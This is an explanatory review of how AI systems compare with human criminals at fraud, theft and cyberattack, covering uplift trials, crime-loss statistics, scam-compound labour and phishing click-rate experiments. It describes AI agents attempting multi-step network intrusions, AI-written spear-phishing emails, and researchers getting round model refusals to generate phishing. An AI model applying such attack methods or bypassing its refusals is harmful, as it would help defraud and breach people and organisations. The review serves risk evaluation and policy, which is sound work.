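# Could AI systems outperform criminals at fraud, theft and cyberattack, and how should the comparison be made?

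## What the comparison is and who stands in for the criminal

AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers test how well AI systems can deceive people, take money and break into computers. Many compare the results with human performance to judge whether the systems could match or outdo criminals. The methods come from criminology, computer security and controlled trials in medicine and psychology.

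In fraud, the criminal lies to get a victim to hand over money. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, describes an ordinary case in which a seller offers free patio furniture on a buy-and-sell site, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In theft, the criminal takes the money without the owner's agreement, for example by using a stranger's banking password to log in and empty the account. Banks often call both fraud, but the two differ in who makes the payment. In an "authorised push payment" scam the victim sends the money, so the login details and device look normal to the bank (*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, 2026). A cyberattack is an unauthorised intrusion into a computer system or a disruption of it. An intruder might enter a hospital's network, lock its files and demand a ransom for the key. The categories overlap, since many intrusions begin with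 a deceptive email to an employee.

The AI systems compared here are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text in response to instructions. A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of the people an AI system is compared with.

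### Three separate questions

Autonomous capability is what an AI system achieves on a task without human help after the instruction. The comparison here is between the model alone and a person alone. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests this capability by having models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Both take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker can attempt every step of an attack.

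Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to AI. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research institute RAND ran for UK AISI. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI tools and compared the two groups within tiers of skill.

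Willingness is how often a model attempts a harmful task when asked, whether or not it succeeds. Squire asked ten commercially hosted models to play the furniture seller, without using any trick to get round refusals. Willingness depends heavily on safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls that stop a deployed model from helping with crime. It differs from unprompted wrongdoing, which is a harmful act that a model commits without being asked. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assign models a theft or a robbery in a simulated world of vaults, prisons and shopping malls. They state that this set-up does not test whether a model would form the intention to commit the crime by itself.

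Whether a model can commit a crime, whether it will agree to, and how much it helps a person are separate questions. A model may be able to empty a bank account but refuse every request to do so, while another may agree and fail at the first step. A model too weak to complete a crime alone may still supply the one skill a novice lacks, and a person can hold a strong model back. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends three groups in every study: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Suppose, with invented figures, that people alone succeed in 20% of attempts, the model alone in 70%, and people with the model in 50%. A study with only the two human groups would show that the model helps people, but not that it succeeds more often without them.

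Usage of "uplift" varies, so it also helps to check what an author means by it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, that UK AISI ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means a change from one model version to the next. OpenAI's meaning involves no human comparison.

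### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Where the outcome is success or failure, let p(AI) be the share of people who succeed with AI and p(control) the share who succeed without it. There are two common ways to state the uplift:

difference = p(AI) − p(control)

ratio = p(AI) ÷ p(control)

Ratios and differences can rank the same results in opposite orders, as two invented trials show. In the first, novices attempt a hard intrusion and their success rate rises from 1% to 4%. In the second, skilled people attempt an easier one and their rate rises from 40% to 60%. The novices seem to be the greater worry if we compare ratios, because their rate quadrupled while the skilled group's rose by a factor of 1.5. But the skilled group gained 20 percentage points and the novices only 3, which suggests the opposite. This problem is well known in medical research, and *Reporting of cluster randomised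 crossover trials*, a reporting guideline, asks for both figures because a ratio alone can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare.

Neither figure gives the number of extra crimes, which also depends on how many people try. If 100,000 novices and 1,000 skilled attackers made one attempt each, AI would add 3,000 successes among the novices and 200 among the skilled attackers.

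Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no unit and so allows comparison across different tasks. It is less useful when the measure is a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. They give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety researcher, but a group that already succeeds more than 20% of the time cannot improve fivefold, however good the AI. The ratio also fails when no one in the control group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. They treat the resulting infinity as a sign that people can now do something they could not do before. This is reasonable, but a small control group can easily have no successes by chance. If none of 50 people succeeds, the true success rate for such people could still be as high as about 6%.

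### Who needs the answer

AI developers have written the comparison into their own safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one threshold for cyberattack. A model crosses it when it gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, and enables that person to find valuable new security flaws. To apply such a rule, a developer must decide whom to recruit as the moderately skilled person and what that person can do unaided.

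Regulators have to decide what developers must disclose and which systems need restrictions. Aguirre and colleagues urge them to require reports on uplift. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models.

Defenders, such as banks and corporate security teams, need to know what kind of change to prepare for. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) separate capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. They argue that the main danger is that stages of an attack that used to need time and expertise will need far less of both. The same reasoning applies to fraud. Squire notes that the cost of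 paying people to talk to victims has traditionally limited it. An AI system that was cheaper than a human scammer could therefore increase the amount of fraud without being any better at it.

### Four choices behind any claim to be "better than criminals"

The first choice is which criminal to compare the AI system with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can suggest a single standard level of human ability where none exists, and this applies especially to offenders. A system can beat the median fraudster and lose badly to the best. In its fraud research, UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* uses three profiles: a non-technical individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. The group is a different kind of opponent from an individual because its members divide the labour, with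 one finding the targets, another doing the talking and a third moving the money. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a point about biological weapons that also applies here. States and similarly well-equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain in their hands may still matter more.

The comparison also depends on how much of the crime a test covers. Criminologists and security specialists describe a crime as an attack chain, the ordered steps from choosing a target to collecting the proceeds. For cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard chain of seven stages, which begins with gathering information about the target and ends with the attacker's objective, such as stealing data. Many tests cover only one stage. The most common format, the capture-the-flag task (CTF), is a security puzzle that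 the player solves by breaking into a prepared system and retrieving a hidden string. An attacker who is good at every stage can still often fail at the whole attack. With a 90% chance of success at each of seven independent stages, an attacker completes all seven only 48% of the time. The furniture test likewise covers the conversation but not the creation of seller and payment accounts, where a real scammer may well get stuck.

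Whether the human or the AI performs better can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human caller persuades 5 people in 100, at a cost of $20 a call, and takes $5,000 from each victim. An AI caller persuades 1 in 100, at 10 cents a call, and takes $50 from each. The human is five times better by success rate, but the AI is forty times better by cost per victim, at $10 against $400. The human is ahead again by profit per call, at $230 against 40 cents. Studies of deceptive email usually report the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test phishing message, which does not measure money lost. Studies of hacking often use time. One widely cited measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

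Finally, the comparison depends on the test conditions. Most prepared targets are passive, meaning that nobody watches the network or throws the intruder out. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests with active defenders and add that tests of attack alone leave out whatever help AI gives to the defence. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the field remains very far from measuring what a system could do in a real environment. The stakes also differ, because a test participant doesn't risk prison for a mistake as an offender does. Scale matters too, since the AI caller in the example above would need 57,500 calls to match the profit of the human's hundred. One person couldn't realistically make that many calls, but software could perhaps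 do it easily if the telephone company didn't notice them.

Another condition is elicitation, the effort made in a test (tools, budget, prompting) to bring out the best a model can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that people and AI systems should get the same instructions and tools. That is a sound rule for comparing cognitive abilities, but criminals are not bound by it, so a forecast of crime should probably give each side the resources it would have in practice.

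### The people in the criminal's place

Researchers can rarely recruit practising criminals and cannot let anyone rob real victims, so they use safe substitutes for the crime and other people in place of the offender. Some studies use no people. In *Game of Phones* (2026), language models play both scammer and target. The paper acknowledges that tactics that work in its simulation would probably fail against people, who respond to psychological pressure. When studies do use human stand-ins, each kind differs from offenders in a different way.

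| Stand-in | Skill | Motive | Tolerance of risk | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | Often above the typical offender in breaking in; little practice in laundering the proceeds | Salary or fee | No arrest to fear, so less need to hide | Agreed targets and methods only |
| Competition players | Strong on puzzles known to have a solution | Prizes, rank, practice | A wrong guess costs time or points | Contest rules, prepared systems |
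| Students and other volunteers | From novice to fairly technical | Payment or interest | Nothing to lose, and easily discouraged | Consent and ethics review |
| Hired chat operators | Practised in conversation, not necessarily in deceit | Wage | No penalty if the other person grows suspicious | Limits on pressure and on taking money |
| Past thefts | Real offenders, mostly successful ones | Gain | Real | The thief ignored them |

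A professional baseline is demanding on skill, since an AI system that beats experienced security testers at an intrusion would very likely beat most offenders at the same intrusion. But it is lenient on choice of target, because a tester has to attack the system named in the contract, whereas an offender can try a thousand systems and enter one that was left unsecured. A tester's success rate may therefore be a poor guide to an offender's income.

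How a study combines its participants matters as much as who they are. Tang and colleagues recruited five AI researchers, graduate students and engineers, let up to three of them try each simulated crime, and counted it as solved if any one succeeded. This method suits their aim of showing that the tasks were possible, but it overstates how well a typical person would do. If three people each have a 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 66% of the time. Competitions raise a different difficulty, because it can be unclear what the AI side consists of. The training company Hack The Box ran a contest in November 2025 with 958 human teams and 120 AI teams. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's report on the event, describes the AI entrants as both "AI-agent teams" and "AI-augmented". The first label suggests autonomous capability, while the second suggests uplift.

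Using volunteers creates problems whatever task they are given. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that researchers in its own field probably cannot recruit a truly representative group of participants, and advises them to record as much about each person as ethics rules allow. It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now contain AI and that participants can consult a chatbot at home, which they have more reason to do when the study pays for good performance. If the control group uses AI in either way, the study will underestimate the uplift.

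The offender's motive is also not always what the table implies. Squire cites UN investigators' estimate that traffickers have forced hundreds of thousands of people to run online scams from guarded compounds, and these workers resemble neither paid volunteers nor ambitious thieves. Past thefts avoid the problem of imitation because real offenders committed them, and researchers can directly compare the sum an offender took with the sum a model can take from a copy of the same system. But past thefts are a biased sample, because failed attempts leave no sum to compare.

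## What crime records show about how well criminals perform

Records of ordinary crime are incomplete because they come mostly from victims, who know what they lost but not how many people the offender tried first, how long the work took or how many accomplices shared the money. A comparison between criminals and AI systems needs those figures too.

### Estimates of total losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints made through the FBI's public website for reporting internet crime. Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The average loss per complaint was $20,699, but it varied greatly between crimes, as the selection below shows (the last column is losses divided by complaints).

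| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

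In business email compromise, the criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, or takes over their email account, to redirect a company's payment. Investment fraud makes up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. The figure for phishing is low partly because a deceptive email may well be the first step in a fraud that the FBI records under another category.

The ransomware figure is the least reliable. The FBI warns that it is artificially low because victims normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some report no amount. A hospital that closed for a week and refused to pay the ransom could be recorded as losing nothing.

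Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance is a non-profit organisation that works with banks, technology companies and governments. According to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), people in 42 countries and territories lost about $442 billion to scams in twelve months. The polling company Opinium questioned 46,000 adults from online panels, and the estimate for each market is a product of three numbers:

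total loss = adult population × share who lost money × mean loss among those who did

In the alliance's survey, 558 of 2,500 respondents in the United States had lost money, $1,086.70 on average, which implies 59.6 million victims and $64.8 billion in losses nationwide. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on more than 5,100 adults, has almost the same total, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Gallup found that 6% of adults had been victims, against 22% in the alliance's survey, but its mean loss of about $4,500 was four times as high, so the two differences roughly cancel out. The alliance discarded at least the top 2% of reported amounts, which may partly explain its lower mean loss.

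The estimate of total losses depends heavily on how large answers are treated, because a few victims account for most of the money. Gallup's median loss was $500, so the half of victims who lost least account for under 6% of the total. One more reported loss of $500,000, if Gallup had kept it, would have raised the national estimate by roughly $26 billion.

Changes of method can have an even larger effect. The alliance's estimate of losses fell from $1.03 trillion, in *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months*, to $442 billion in its 2025 report. The older figure was extrapolated to the whole world, while the newer one covers only the 42 markets, and the alliance cautions against comparing them. The report's notes on method explain this, although the trade site Commsrisk, in *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, complained that the alliance never explained the drop. The alliance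 then changed its method again. As it explains in *Measuring What Matters*, it now asks people to confirm large losses and rejects most claims that exceed a household's annual income. In the 2025 survey, 19% of adults across 13 Asian markets had lost money, compared with 9% in the 2026 survey, also of 13 Asian markets. The number of victims is unlikely to have halved in a year, so most of the fall probably comes from the stricter questions.

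A third approach starts from the FBI's total and corrects for unreported crimes. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the total by 7.1 and arrives at $148.2 billion for 2025. Gallup's survey implies a similar factor for the number of cases, since only 13% of scams reached the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. The factor for money is probably smaller. The average loss reported to the FBI is more than four times Gallup's mean loss, which suggests that people report large losses more often than small ones (though the FBI also counts companies). Gallup's own total is only about three times the FBI's. A factor of seven therefore looks too high, and the true figure for the United States is probably well below $148 billion.

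### Sales per spam message

These totals leave out failed attempts, which are counted in a conversion rate, the share of messages that end in a sale. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this rate from inside Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for its operators. The researchers ran eight machines that Storm used as relays between the operators' servers and the computers that sent the messages. When campaign instructions passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the web links with links to their own copies of the advertised sites. The copies recorded visits but could not infect a computer or take card details, so a "sale" in the study is an attempt to buy.

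*Spamalytics* covered 469 million messages in three campaigns, one for an online pharmacy and two that tried to infect more computers. The pharmacy campaign accounted for 347.6 million of the messages, according to lecture slides on the study. Buytaert's blog post, also called *Spamalytics*, cites a BBC report that the campaign made one sale per 12.5 million messages, which works out to about 28 sales.

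Whether such a low rate is profitable depends on the cost of sending. Kanich and colleagues cite a retail price of just under $80 per million messages and a commission of 40–50% for whoever brings in the customer. At that price, the messages needed to make one sale would cost about $1,000, and the customer would have to spend at least $2,000 for the spammer to break even. Spamming is profitable only if sending costs far less, as it might for people who control the hijacked computers.

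The rate was measured on one network in one spring, and rates vary enormously between campaigns. Kanich and colleagues also mention a 2003 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a spammer whose reported rate was 0.00036, or 3,600 sales from ten million messages, which is about 4,500 times higher. The pharmacy's customers also wanted the product, so their purchases are a poor measure of how well criminals deceive people. The 2008 figure is therefore very easy for AI to beat and not very informative as a baseline.

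### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

Many frauds require somebody to answer each reply, unlike those where a web page can take the order. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many fraudulent emails told a notorious and implausible story about a Nigerian fortune when a better story would draw more replies. He argued that the scammer gains by putting sceptical people off, because someone who exchanges twenty messages and then refuses to pay has wasted the scammer's time. The people who still reply to an absurd email are mostly those who are likely to pay.

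Herley's model treats this as a problem of sorting people with imperfect information. In simplified notation:

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

A scammer emails N people, of whom a share d would eventually pay. A share t of these eventual payers replies, and each reply brings the scammer a gain of G. A share f of everyone else also replies, and each of those replies costs C to pursue. A more plausible email raises both t and f. Because d is tiny, even a small rise in f can bring in far more useless replies than useful ones.

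Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay. In this invented example, each payer is worth $2,000 and each wasted conversation costs $20. A plausible email draws replies from 80 payers and 10,000 people who would never pay, so the scammer takes in $160,000, spends $200,000 and loses $40,000. An absurd email draws replies from 30 payers and 100 others, for a profit of $58,000. If software cut the cost of a wasted conversation to 20 cents, the plausible email would make $158,000 and the absurd one about $60,000. The plausible email would then be more profitable, and many people whom scammers had ignored would become worth pursuing.

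A human scammer's low reply rate may therefore be a choice, and drawing more replies would not in itself show that an AI system was more skilled. But Herley's paper presents a model and does not study what scammers intend. They may simply copy emails that worked for someone else. The best evidence for his view of labour costs comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 145 insiders from the romance-baiting business for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In this fraud, the scammer builds a relationship by text message over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. One former worker described having to find out a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. These scammers do avoid wasting labour on poor prospects, but they sort people by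 asking questions, and their opening messages are friendly and believable.

### Criminal businesses as teams

In the same interviews, Gressel and colleagues spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and to 30 more senior people, including managers and money launderers. They mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, of whom 87% contacted targets and built trust. The other 13%, about 39 people, handled the financial exploitation, overall management, money laundering and technology. Once workers had won a victim's trust, they had to hand the victim over to a senior specialist.

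Little of the front-line work required special talent or equipment. Managers trained beginners and gave them scripts to copy and paste. One worker had heard that a replica investment website cost a little over $200, and the identity papers for a social media profile cost $70–100. The person an AI system would replace in these conversations is therefore often a coerced beginner with a script. Comparing the system with a gifted persuader would set the standard too high for this job, but a comparison with a beginner would not show how well it could do the work of the specialist who extracts the money.

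The staffing figures also put a rough limit on what automation could achieve. If software took over all the contact and trust-building but the other 39 people could handle no more victims than before, the division would need fewer workers but earn no more. If managers could instead retrain all 300 people for the remaining jobs, output might rise by a factor of up to 7.7 (300 ÷ 39). Both cases are simplifications, because Gressel and colleagues did not measure which job limits the number of victims.

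Fraud may often fail when criminals try to move the money. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, cites FBI data showing that the bureau's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million (58%). A criminal can therefore deceive a victim successfully and still lose the proceeds at the bank. But the $1.16 billion equals only about 6% of all reported losses, so most thefts never reached this team. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion passed through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years, which suggests that large groups have found ways to move stolen money.

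Some schemes need a person on the spot. In courier scams, software can make the telephone call, but someone has to collect the cash or gold from the victim. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

Ransomware groups divide their labour too. The best-known evidence is the internal chat of Conti, a Russian-speaking group, which a leaker published in early 2022 after the group declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The messages show an organisation much like a software company, with managers, recruiters and salaried programmers. Some staff tested whether antivirus products would detect the group's software, others broke into networks, and others negotiated with victims. Many groups divide the work further by lending their software to outside partners, who carry out the intrusions and keep a share of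 the ransom. Specialist brokers also sell access to networks they have already broken into.

This division of labour makes ransomware offenders harder to count. The ten most-reported ransomware variants accounted for 56.8% of the incidents in the FBI's 2025 data, but many separate partners may use one variant, and one team may use several. The division of labour also means that the human baseline for a complete ransomware attack is a group with suppliers. A lone hacker who fails at the third stage may be very good at the first two, and could sell the access to other criminals instead of finishing the attack.

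### Skilled attackers in a simulated network

Victims' complaints contain almost no information about how an intruder works once inside a network, so researchers have to watch people attack a prepared one. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the ReSCIND programme to find out whether defenders can exploit attackers' habits of mind. In one of its projects, GAMBiT, cybersecurity professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Kim, Carney and colleagues analysed 33 of these professionals in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025). A monitoring system raised alerts about suspicious traffic, and a language model helped to sort the alerts into eleven types of technique.

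Reconnaissance, the search for information about the network, made up 71% of the 1,964 actions recorded in the alerts. The alerts show 19 of the 33 people using techniques to gain a first foothold, 13 moving from one machine to another and only 3 taking data out, so two days may be too short for most skilled people to complete such an attack. But the alerts are an imperfect record, because a noisy scan can set off many of them while a careful theft sets off none. The average of about 60 recorded actions per person, or fewer than four an hour, is also a poor guide to pace, because it leaves out the time people spent reading, thinking and trying things that raised no alert.

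Kim and colleagues compared each person's tactics with the results of psychological tests taken beforehand. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines 2.3 times as often, relative to reconnaissance. Those more inclined to take risks made more attempts to get in. Whether someone competed in the expert or the open division did not significantly predict which techniques they chose. The experts may still have been better, because the analysis covered what people tried and not whether it worked. The sample was also small, and the researchers excluded 31 other participants with incomplete data.

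### Offenders who leave no record

Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams, or one in 2,000. The estimate depends on a guess about the number of offenders, but even if it is ten times too low, only a tiny minority are caught. They are unlikely to be typical, because careless offenders are easier to find, so court records probably understate the skill of the best criminals. Victims' complaints overstate how well criminals perform, because they leave out offenders who never succeed. Nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

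Insider accounts are also biased. Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and most had been low-level workers. The Conti messages cover one unusually large group and became public only because of a political quarrel. Small, disciplined groups that keep quiet and pay their members well are the least likely to appear in either source.

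Recent records also include crimes committed with the help of AI, so they don't show how well criminals perform without it. The FBI labelled only 2% of its 2025 complaints as AI-related, but this figure may be too low because victims usually cannot tell who or what wrote a message. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds already use language models widely. The 2008 spam study avoids this problem, but email filters and criminal methods have changed a great deal since then.

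### Which baselines rest on measurement

Measurements exist for the loss per reported case, the sales rate of one spam campaign in 2008, the staffing of one scam division and the actions of 33 professionals on one simulated network. A researcher can compare an AI system with any of these, as long as the conclusion covers only what was measured. Reported cases, for example, are a biased sample. National loss totals, by contrast, are estimates, and those for the United States in 2025 range from $20.9 billion to $148.2 billion.

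The figures most useful for a comparison with AI are still guesses. They include the share of scam conversations that end in payment, the cost of each victim to the criminal, the failure rate of real intrusions and the income of a typical offender. For example, Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the UN estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of forced scam workers. That works out to $36,000 per worker if there are 200,000 of them, but $14,400 if there are 500,000. Neither figure includes unreported losses or victims in other countries, and some of the workers run other kinds of scam. An AI system that earned $20,000 a year could be better or worse than the average scam worker, depending on which headcount is right.

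## Experiments that send human and AI scams to real people

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by running the scam themselves. They know how many people they approached, how many responded and what each attempt cost, and they can send human-written and AI-written messages to similar recipients at the same time. But they have to count a harmless act instead of a theft.

### What researchers count instead of stolen money

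The safest method is to ask people to judge scam messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written spear-phishing emails (deceptive emails tailored to one recipient), while another rated real ones from an industry archive. The paper notes that testing such emails on the people they target would raise substantial ethical concerns. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also knew they were judging simulated phishing, so the results do not estimate how often real phishing succeeds. Ratings can show which details make a message believable, but people judging emails probably pay more attention than people clearing an inbox.

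Other researchers send the messages to real inboxes and count who clicks. A click is closer to a crime, but the victim still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and this later step can change which email works better. Suppose one email draws 100 clicks per 1,000 recipients, and 30% of the people who click enter a password. A second email draws 240 clicks per 1,000, but from warier people, and only 10% of them enter one. The first email yields 30 passwords and the second yields 24. Herley made a similar point about Nigerian scam emails, where more replies can mean less profit.

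### An AI system level with experts in a small test

The best-known comparison is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails and revealed the real purpose only afterwards, because people who expect phishing look for it. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups.

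| Group | How the researchers produced the email | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, edited until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering research work to students | 54% |
| Automated AI | An individual email for each person, with no human input | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the research or the text | 56% |

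The automated system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for each participant and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. Most models refused requests that openly mentioned phishing, but the researchers easily got around these refusals. The search produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases and a profile of the wrong person in 4%. In the group with human help, a person changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a few words.

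Both models date from 2024, and the example emails give application deadlines in November of that year. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same four click rates from the same 101 people, so its publication date makes the evidence look newer than it is.

Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as "on par" with those of human experts. How much this means depends on the size of the groups. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a click rate is:

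interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of people. The paper lists 25 people in both the human-expert group and the automated group, but no whole number of clicks out of 25 makes 54%. The closest fit for the automated group is 14 clicks from 26 people. With those figures, the interval of plausible true rates runs from about 35% to 73%.

The difference between the AI and the experts is even less certain, because both rates could be wrong. The observed difference is zero, but its interval extends about 27 percentage points in each direction, so a test of this size could easily have missed a large advantage for either one. "On par" can therefore mean only that the experiment found no difference and that an enormous one is unlikely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the researchers would have needed roughly 375 people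 in each group. They had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people altogether, but they assumed a large effect. The sample was large enough to show that the AI emails beat ordinary spam, where the interval for the difference runs from 19 to 65 points.

The formula also doesn't account for how much results vary from one expert-written email to another. Everyone in the human-expert group received the same email, so the experiment sampled about 25 readers but only one piece of human writing. Another email by the same experts could have done far better or worse. The comparison was also uneven because the AI wrote an individual email to each person.

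Many participants may never have read their email. Only 60 of the 101 either claimed their reward within a week or clicked, so the rates among people who saw the message could be higher than those in the table. It is unclear how much higher, because the researchers counted anyone who clicked as active.

An automated email cost about 4 cents. To estimate the cost of human work, Heiding and colleagues researched four targets by hand and wrote an email to each, which took about 34 minutes per target. But the human email with the 54% click rate was a group email. If it also took 34 minutes to prepare, that is less than a minute and a half per recipient. Automation therefore saves much less if we compare the emails that participants actually received.

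### An expert ahead of the AI in a large test

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), presented at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. They worked with TU Braunschweig, a German university, and included 7,741 of its employees as part of compulsory phishing training. Their software searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them.

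From these 4,010 people, the researchers picked 100 at random. One senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote each of them an individual email, spending five minutes reading about the person and two minutes writing. Another 3,310 people received individual emails from an automated system. The remaining 600, along with everyone who had no public information, received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

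| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Individual, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Individual, human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the automated individual emails, but they divided the clicks by the 3,310 emails sent, whereas for the other groups they divided by emails delivered. Using the 3,177 delivered changes the rate only slightly. Either way, the human's emails had more than twice the click rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the human is about 16% to 33%, well above the AI's 9% to 11%.

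The generic emails come closer to showing that human and AI scams are equally effective. Their click rates differed by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.3 points in each direction, so this test was far more precise than the one with 101 people. But it compared only two emails, and they were on different subjects. The human email was a password-reset message much like those in the university's earlier training, while the AI email was an invitation to a survey. Czybik and colleagues report that a study by Bethany and colleagues also found that AI-written generic emails could match human ones in a university.

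The paper's main claim is that individual AI emails almost triple the click rate of generic phishing. This estimate is probably too high, because most recipients of generic emails had no public information online, while all recipients of individual emails had some. The two groups may differ in how often they read email or in what they click on. Among people with public information, 32 of the 547 generic emails delivered led to a click, or 5.9%. The click rate for individual AI emails was about 1.8 times as high.

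More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. Czybik and colleagues found that with long profiles the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, which may have made the emails less convincing. People with a large public presence might also be harder to deceive, perhaps because they receive more unwanted email. They clicked slightly less on generic emails too, but the groups were too small to tell whether the difference was real.

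### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference between the experiments is the human experts' task. Heiding and colleagues compared AI emails written for individuals with one email that experts wrote for a group. Czybik and colleagues gave the human and the AI the same task, with the same kind of public information and the same choice of fictional senders, so their experiment is the better test of whether a human or an AI writes a more effective email to an individual.

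The experiment by Czybik and colleagues is a worse test of what AI can do at its best than the test with 101 people. They ran small open models on their own hardware, both for privacy and to imitate a criminal who avoids commercial services. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all date from late 2024 or early 2025. The system read only the first five search results for each address. The test with 101 people used a stronger model that could choose what to read and also had each person's affiliation and field from the sign-up form.

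The recipients also differed, which probably explains why click rates were so much higher in the smaller study. The German employees had received a warning a week before the first emails, with training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers in the smaller study expected emails from strangers, and many were students who might well want the research work on offer. But a warning would lower the click rate for both human and AI emails, so it cannot easily explain why the human did better.

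The 24.2% is what one researcher achieved with seven minutes per person. A better model could exceed it, as could a criminal who spent a day on each target, so Czybik and colleagues have no good reason to regard it as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. Their description of the AI result as a lower bound is more convincing, because ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models when they tried it with a few volunteers.

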